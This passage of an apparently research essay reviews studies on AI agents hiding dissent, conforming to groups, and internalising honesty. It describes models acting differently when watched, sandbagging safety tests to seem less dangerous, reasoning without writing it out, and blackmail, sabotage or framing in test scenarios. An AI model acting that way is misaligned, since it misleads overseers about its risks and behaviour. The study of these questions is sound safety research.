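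Larger groups can hide even more disagreement. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) gave 16 of 20 agents a private objection to a policy and let the group discuss the policy. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, between 64 and 94 per cent of these dissenters made neutral or supportive statements in public. In the original prompt, YS told them that they wanted to fit in and that most people seemed to support the policy. When YS removed both statements, the rates were still between 52 and 92 per cent.

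An agent then objected openly and asked whether it was the only one. In seven of the eight models, this raised public opposition by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26 of the 100 scenarios. In the eighth, GPT-4o, it did so in 48. Human groups, by contrast, can change their behaviour quickly when members learn how many others privately disagree.

The amount of authority behind the policy made no significant difference, which counts against the view that agents were protecting their prospects. If they were weighing consequences, an order from the chief executive should have silenced more of them than a hint from peers. A general tendency to be agreeable in discussions would explain this result better.

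*Phantom Consensus* (2026) proposes a way to test whether agents go along with a group because they misjudge what the other members think. In its benchmark, each agent gives a private decision, a public decision and a guess at what the others privately think, and is then shown the others' recorded decisions. An agent that conformed only because it misread the group should then return to its own judgement, while one that conformed to please the group's leader might not.

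### Social pressure or repeated text

Many studies of conformity in language models follow Solomon Asch, who asked people simple questions after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that people conform in about 32 per cent of such trials, and it tests models with seven unanimous peers. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) found that models tend to keep their opinion until disagreement reaches a threshold and then change it abruptly. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70 per cent of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini did so when only a minority disagreed.

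But a model may change its answer without responding to the peers at all. In Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, six small open models answered a question, saw the same wrong answer asserted six times, and answered again. This is how often they abandoned a correct answer:

| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| **A request to double-check** | 10.3% |
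| **The wrong answer, attributed to numbered persons** | 57.4% |
| **The wrong answer, with no speaker** | 66.5% |
| **The wrong answer, attributed to a panel of experts** | 79.4% |

Much of what looks like deference to other people may therefore be a response to repeated text. This is a serious problem for experiments that only count how many answers change. It matters less for the debates, because the junior agent gives its public and private answers after reading the same history, so repetition alone can't explain why they differ.

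An agent's public and private answers can also differ without the agent hiding disagreement. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten agents discussed a factual question while up to three of them kept asserting a false answer. When three did so, the others gave the false answer in private in 51.6 per cent of turns but endorsed it in public in only 19.7 per cent. Most of those who gave it in private hedged or ignored the claim in the discussion. These agents had no career to protect and had not been asked to please anyone. The claim had changed their private answers more than their public statements, the reverse of what happened to the manager on the promotion committee.

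Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined models' internal representations instead of asking for a private answer. They used questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Família, a model has to identify Spain. A model that answers Madrid may switch to Rome when its scripted peers all answer Rome. They measured whether the model still represented the original country when it gave the peers' answer.

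In three of four models, the original country, or other middle step, was often among the 100 words or word pieces the model was most ready to produce. It appeared there 85, 22 and 24 percentage points more often than an unrelated one. The fourth model barely represented it at first. When the researchers hid the model's earlier answer, all four models represented the middle step, by margins of 25 to 43 points, so the effect did not come merely from having the earlier answer available.

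This is evidence that a model can change its answer without losing the reasoning behind the first one. The same models also represented the country behind their peers' answer, so the result doesn't show that they secretly believed Madrid was right. The representation of the original country also didn't always influence the outcome. When Ni and Zou strengthened it, the two Qwen models returned to their first answer but Gemma did not.

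### When the evaluator is the audience

Researchers read a model's confidential answers. A model that suspects this may write for them, and its public and confidential answers could then agree because it is equally careful in both. Models seem to distinguish between kinds of attention. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), they elaborated more when told they had an audience and used a more varied vocabulary when told that someone was monitoring them.

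Changes in style are fairly harmless, but a model that recognises a safety test could change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers awareness of evaluation together with deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model that deliberately did badly on such a test would appear less dangerous than it was.

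Training that rewards or penalises what a model discloses can create a similar problem. If developers penalised models for giving different answers in public and in private, a model might give the same answer in both settings while still deferring to whoever controls its promotion.

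## When an instrumental objective becomes a final one

Some traders would tell a tourist about a weak spring even on the stall's last day, when honesty can bring them no more business. The argument that repeated interaction can produce such traders has three premises:

1. Repeated interaction rewards a behaviour, such as honest dealing.
2. A simple disposition to behave that way captures most of the reward, and costs less than working out each time whether the behaviour pays.
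3. The disposition persists when the reward stops.

If all three premises hold, an agent that began dealing honestly to earn commissions will continue to do so without them. The first premise holds only where partners respond to past conduct and the agent cares about later rounds. Otherwise, the agent has no instrumental reason to be honest that it could later internalise.

The second premise depends on how much effort it takes to assess each sale. Suppose that keeping quiet about a defect earns the trader an extra 10 in only one sale out of 50, because the customer is leaving town and knows nobody there. A trader who assesses every customer gains an average of 0.2 per sale, before counting the effort. A trader who always warns customers does better than this one if the time and attention each assessment takes are worth 0.5, but worse if they are worth 0.1. An agent that can assess each sale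 with little effort therefore has less use for a fixed disposition.

### Rewarding the means

Reinforcement learning normally takes the reward function as given. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, note that this leaves the source of the rewards unexplained and look for it in evolution. They suggest that evolution selects only for reproductive success, or fitness, but must give animals rewards they can learn from.

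In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues define the optimal reward function as the one that produces the highest average fitness across a range of environments when an agent learns from it over its lifetime. Fitness is a score for the agent's whole lifetime, and the agent never sees that score, so the optimal reward function can differ from fitness itself.

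In one experiment, a simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm that it could see only when standing on it. Each time the bird ate, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. A bird rewarded only for eating averaged 1.1 worms, because it learned to expect food where it had found food before and got stuck. A bird that moved at random averaged 61. The best reward function gave a small weight (0.147) to eating and a large one (0.989) to actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place. With that reward, the bird averaged 409 worms.

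In a second experiment, a Q-learner could get food from two closed boxes, but only by eating immediately after opening one. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent a reward of −0.01 when a box had just begun to open and −0.05 most of the rest of the time. The agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, so it had already learned to open them when the food arrived.

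These results support the second premise for agents with limits, such as the bird's faulty model of its world or the box-opener's short life. Singh and colleagues point out that an agent with enough time, a stable environment and a good enough learning method would eventually do as well if it were rewarded only for eating.

However, no agent in these experiments changed its own goals. The researchers chose each agent's reward function, and the agent kept it for life. What an agent learns during its life goes into its value function, which corresponds to what psychologists call secondary reward. A sound that predicts food becomes rewarding to an animal, but stops being rewarding unless food keeps following it. Primary rewards, such as the chance to explore, don't fade this way.

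A trader's good reputation starts out as a secondary reward. Suppose the trader values a customer's trust at 10, and after each sale moves this estimate a tenth of the way towards what the trust brought in. If trust then stops bringing in anything, the estimate falls below 5 after seven more sales. Ordinary value learning therefore counts against the third premise. For this kind of learner, internalising honesty would mean moving it from the value function into the reward function.

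### Dispositions that others can see

A fixed disposition may also bring benefits that calculation can't. In 1988, the economist Robert Frank argued that sincere emotions make commitments believable. People will leave money with someone who would feel guilty about stealing it, even if they can't check afterwards. They will avoid cheating someone who would take revenge even at a loss to themselves. Such a person forgoes some gains but gets opportunities that a purely calculating person doesn't. This works only if the emotion is visible, for example in a blush, and hard to fake.

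The indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992, gives this argument a mathematical form. Agents act on their preferences, but their actual payoffs determine which preferences spread. A preference can include guilt, which changes what an agent does without adding to its payoff.

Suppose a customer who will never return can buy a watch or walk away. If the customer buys a sound watch, the trader and the customer each gain 2. If the watch is faulty, the trader gains 3 and the customer loses 1. If the customer walks away, both get 0. A calculating trader supplies a faulty watch, while a scrupulous one supplies a sound watch because cheating would bring too much guilt. Traders who earn more train more apprentices, who become calculating or scrupulous like their teachers.

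If customers can't tell scrupulous traders from the others, they buy only when more than a third of traders are scrupulous. Now suppose a customer sometimes recognises a trader's character with certainty and otherwise learns nothing. The table gives each type of trader's average payoff per customer, with the scrupulous trader's first.

| How often customers recognise character | Under a third of traders scrupulous | Over a third scrupulous |
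|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 0 and 0 | 2 and 3 |
| **20% of the time** | 0.4 and 0 | 2 and 2.4 |
| **50% of the time** | 1 and 0 | 2 and 1.5 |
| **Always** | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

When customers never recognise character, scruples are a handicap wherever there is any trade. If customers recognise it 20 per cent of the time, scruples spread while they are rare and decline once they are common, so about a third of traders end up scrupulous. At 50 per cent, scruples take over. The scrupulous trader is in effect a commitment type, and the example shows how such a type could arise.

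*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studies this question for two-person games between randomly matched players. A stable outcome must be efficient if players can observe each other's preferences, but if they can't, it must be a Nash equilibrium of the actual payoffs. A hidden taste for honesty therefore can't sustain honest dealing that a payoff-maximiser would abandon.

The quality of the observation matters as well as its frequency. When scruples are rare, an occasional clear sign of character supports them more than a constant vague one. The earlier work found that even a rare signal can destabilise a strict equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by changing strategy alone) if it fully reveals the other player's preferences. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that an almost uninformative signal can't do this, however often players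 receive it. Similarly, in the watch market, if only 1 per cent of traders are scrupulous, a favourable impression persuades a customer to buy only if such impressions are right more than 98 per cent of the time.

AI agents can benefit in this way only if their partners can distinguish sincere honesty from calculated honesty. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity, but customers usually can't.

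### How long a learned disposition lasts

Frank's argument explains why a lasting disposition might be useful, but not whether experience can produce one. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this question with a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, all copies face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment then rewards one of the two actions. Copies that took it reproduce, and the others disappear.

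Suppose the environment rewards the task 80 per cent of the time and conduct the rest. If every copy always chooses the task, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of copies choose the task and 20 per cent choose conduct, although each copy is then right only 68 per cent of the time. Brennan and colleagues call it socialisation when a population learns such proportions from human rewards.

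Their learner keeps a count for each kind of situation. Suppose it has met watches with weak springs N times, and people rewarded the warning every time. It then moves to a training environment that rewards only sales. After n more such watches, the share of copies that keep quiet is

(1 + n) / (2 + N + n)

With N = 100, about 1 per cent keep quiet at first, and it takes 100 contrary experiences before half of them do. Undoing the lesson takes as long as learning it did. The first lapse comes much sooner, though. If a tester checks one randomly chosen copy each time, these are the results:

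| Times people rewarded the warning | Contrary experiences until half keep quiet | Contrary experiences until a lapse is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 10 | 4 |
| **100** | 100 | 12 |
| **1,000** | 1,000 | 37 |

The delay before the first lapse grows only with the square root of N and shrinks as more copies operate at once. With 1,000 rewarded warnings, the delay falls from 37 to 4 when a tester checks 100 copies each time.

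This resistance depends on memory. A learner that moves a tenth of the way towards each new result stops being mostly honest within seven contrary experiences, no matter how long people had rewarded it for honesty. The arithmetic is the same as for the trader's fading estimate of trust.

Brennan and colleagues found a similar difference in small neural networks that learned to predict which action would earn the reward. Each network first had about 139 experiences of each situation in the human environment. A network that kept training on its whole history broke absolute rules 12 per cent of the time after 21 contrary experiences per situation, while one that learned only from the newest example broke them more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four.

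The training target also mattered. Networks that learned by repeating their own rewarded actions never broke a rule in the situations they had trained on, but when the task was worth twice as much as any in training, they broke it 69 per cent of the time with rehearsal and 83 per cent without.

The model offers qualified support for the third premise. It assumes that every copy faces the same uncertainty, that unrewarded copies leave no descendants, and that the agent can recognise each kind of situation. If each copy faced an independent risk instead, it would be best to always choose the action that is rewarded more often. The experiments used small networks, and Brennan and colleagues have proposed but not run a test on a language model.

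It also matters whether the reward stops or reverses. If the new environment rewarded neither action, the agent's counts would stay the same and it would remain honest indefinitely. If the environment rewarded silence, the agent would gradually become less honest. In both cases the agent acts on a record of past rewards. Brennan and colleagues keep the agent's objectives fixed and change only how it settles conflicts between them. The model therefore shows how a habit can outlast its usefulness, but not that the agent has acquired a new final goal.

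A disposition that no experience can change also has a drawback. Brennan and colleagues compare the learner with an agent whose designer has completely ruled out an action. If people reward that action 5 per cent of the time, a population of such agents dies out after 20 encounters on average. In an environment that may change, selection can favour agents that can still unlearn what they once had reason to do.

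### How far a trained disposition reaches

A disposition may last a long time but apply only in a narrow range of situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave well in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before this training, the model took the harmful option 22 per cent of the time.

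The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also contained careful reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The most efficient method used conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These conversations were quite unlike the test, but training on them matched the other method's best results with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also led to better behaviour in a broader audit.

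This is a problem for the argument about repeated interaction. Customers who return to an honest stall reward the warning without explaining why warnings matter, so their rewards resemble the first kind of training more than the last. An agent might learn from them to mention weak springs but not a cracked case.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the effects lasted by training a smaller model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and then putting it through reinforcement learning. The improvement lasted, but the later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, unlike the sales-only environment, where the reward favours breaking the rule. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating earns reward.

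They were also concerned that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it. Models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often, which suggests more than memorisation. However, after this training the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Claude Sonnet 4 had also behaved worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, so some of its good conduct evidently depended on its playing the character of Claude.

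Lindsey, writing from the same company seven months later, was more pessimistic. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results on a narrower question. AI agents devised training methods for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each method targeted one failure at a time, so these results are compatible with Lindsey's view that training seldom changes a model's character as a whole.

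### Honest on the last day

Suppose a software agent has run the stall for 200 days, and customers have rewarded its warnings every day. The owner tells it that the stall closes tonight and that nobody will trace today's sales. An agent that cares only about commissions should now keep quiet, but this one still warns the last customer.

It may have internalised honesty, but the counting learner could behave the same way without valuing honesty. What the counting learner does depends on how it classifies the last day. If it treats the last day as one more day at the stall, it keeps quiet with probability 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent. If it treats the last day as a new kind of situation, it has no relevant experience and keeps quiet half the time.

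The agent may also doubt that the stall is closing, suspect a test, or imitate honest shopkeepers in its training text. Even if the tester could rule out all of these, habit could still explain the agent's honesty. A better test changes what honesty requires, so that a habit of giving the usual warning and a goal of informing the customer lead to different actions.

| Situation on the last day | Goal of informing the customer | Habit of giving the usual warning |
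|---|---|---|
| **The customer can't understand the usual warning** | Finds another way to explain | Repeats it or gives up |
| **The customer already knows about the spring** | Sees no need to warn | Warns anyway |
| **The watch has an unfamiliar defect** | Mentions it | Probably says nothing |
| **The agent hasn't checked the watch** | Checks it | Checks only if that is part of the routine |

These predictions follow from the definitions. A rich enough set of habits could imitate any one of the responses in the middle column, but it would have more difficulty producing all of them in situations the agent had never met. If an agent did produce them all, the tester would still have to rule out that it was following an instruction to keep customers informed. The tester would also have to check that the agent first learned honesty as a means to another goal, because an agent built to value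 honesty would not have internalised it.

Increasing the reward for silence is a weaker test than it seems of whether an agent values honesty for its own sake. An agent that warns when silence would earn an extra 5 but not when it would earn 500 may still value honesty that way, just as a person can love a house and still sell it for enough money. The counting learner, by contrast, ignores how much a sale is worth. Honesty that never varies with the stakes is therefore at least as consistent with a habit as with a deeply held goal.

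Repeating the last day many times would help test a learner whose reward function the tester can hold fixed. Honesty that is only a learned value should fade as the agent discovers that it has no consequences, whereas honesty that is part of the reward should persist as long as that part outweighs the gain from silence. With a language model, further training might change the goal itself, so the tester should keep the parameters fixed and clear the log.

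The evidence from existing agents is thin. The reasoning models in the gossip study had apparently not internalised generosity, since they mostly refused to donate in games with a known end. GPT-4o mini's unobserved donations are also weak evidence, because it had no earlier period in which donating benefited it and may have been copying generous people. Stronger evidence would come from an agent that learned to warn customers because warnings brought them back, then spent the morning of its last day checking the remaining stock for weak springs without being asked.
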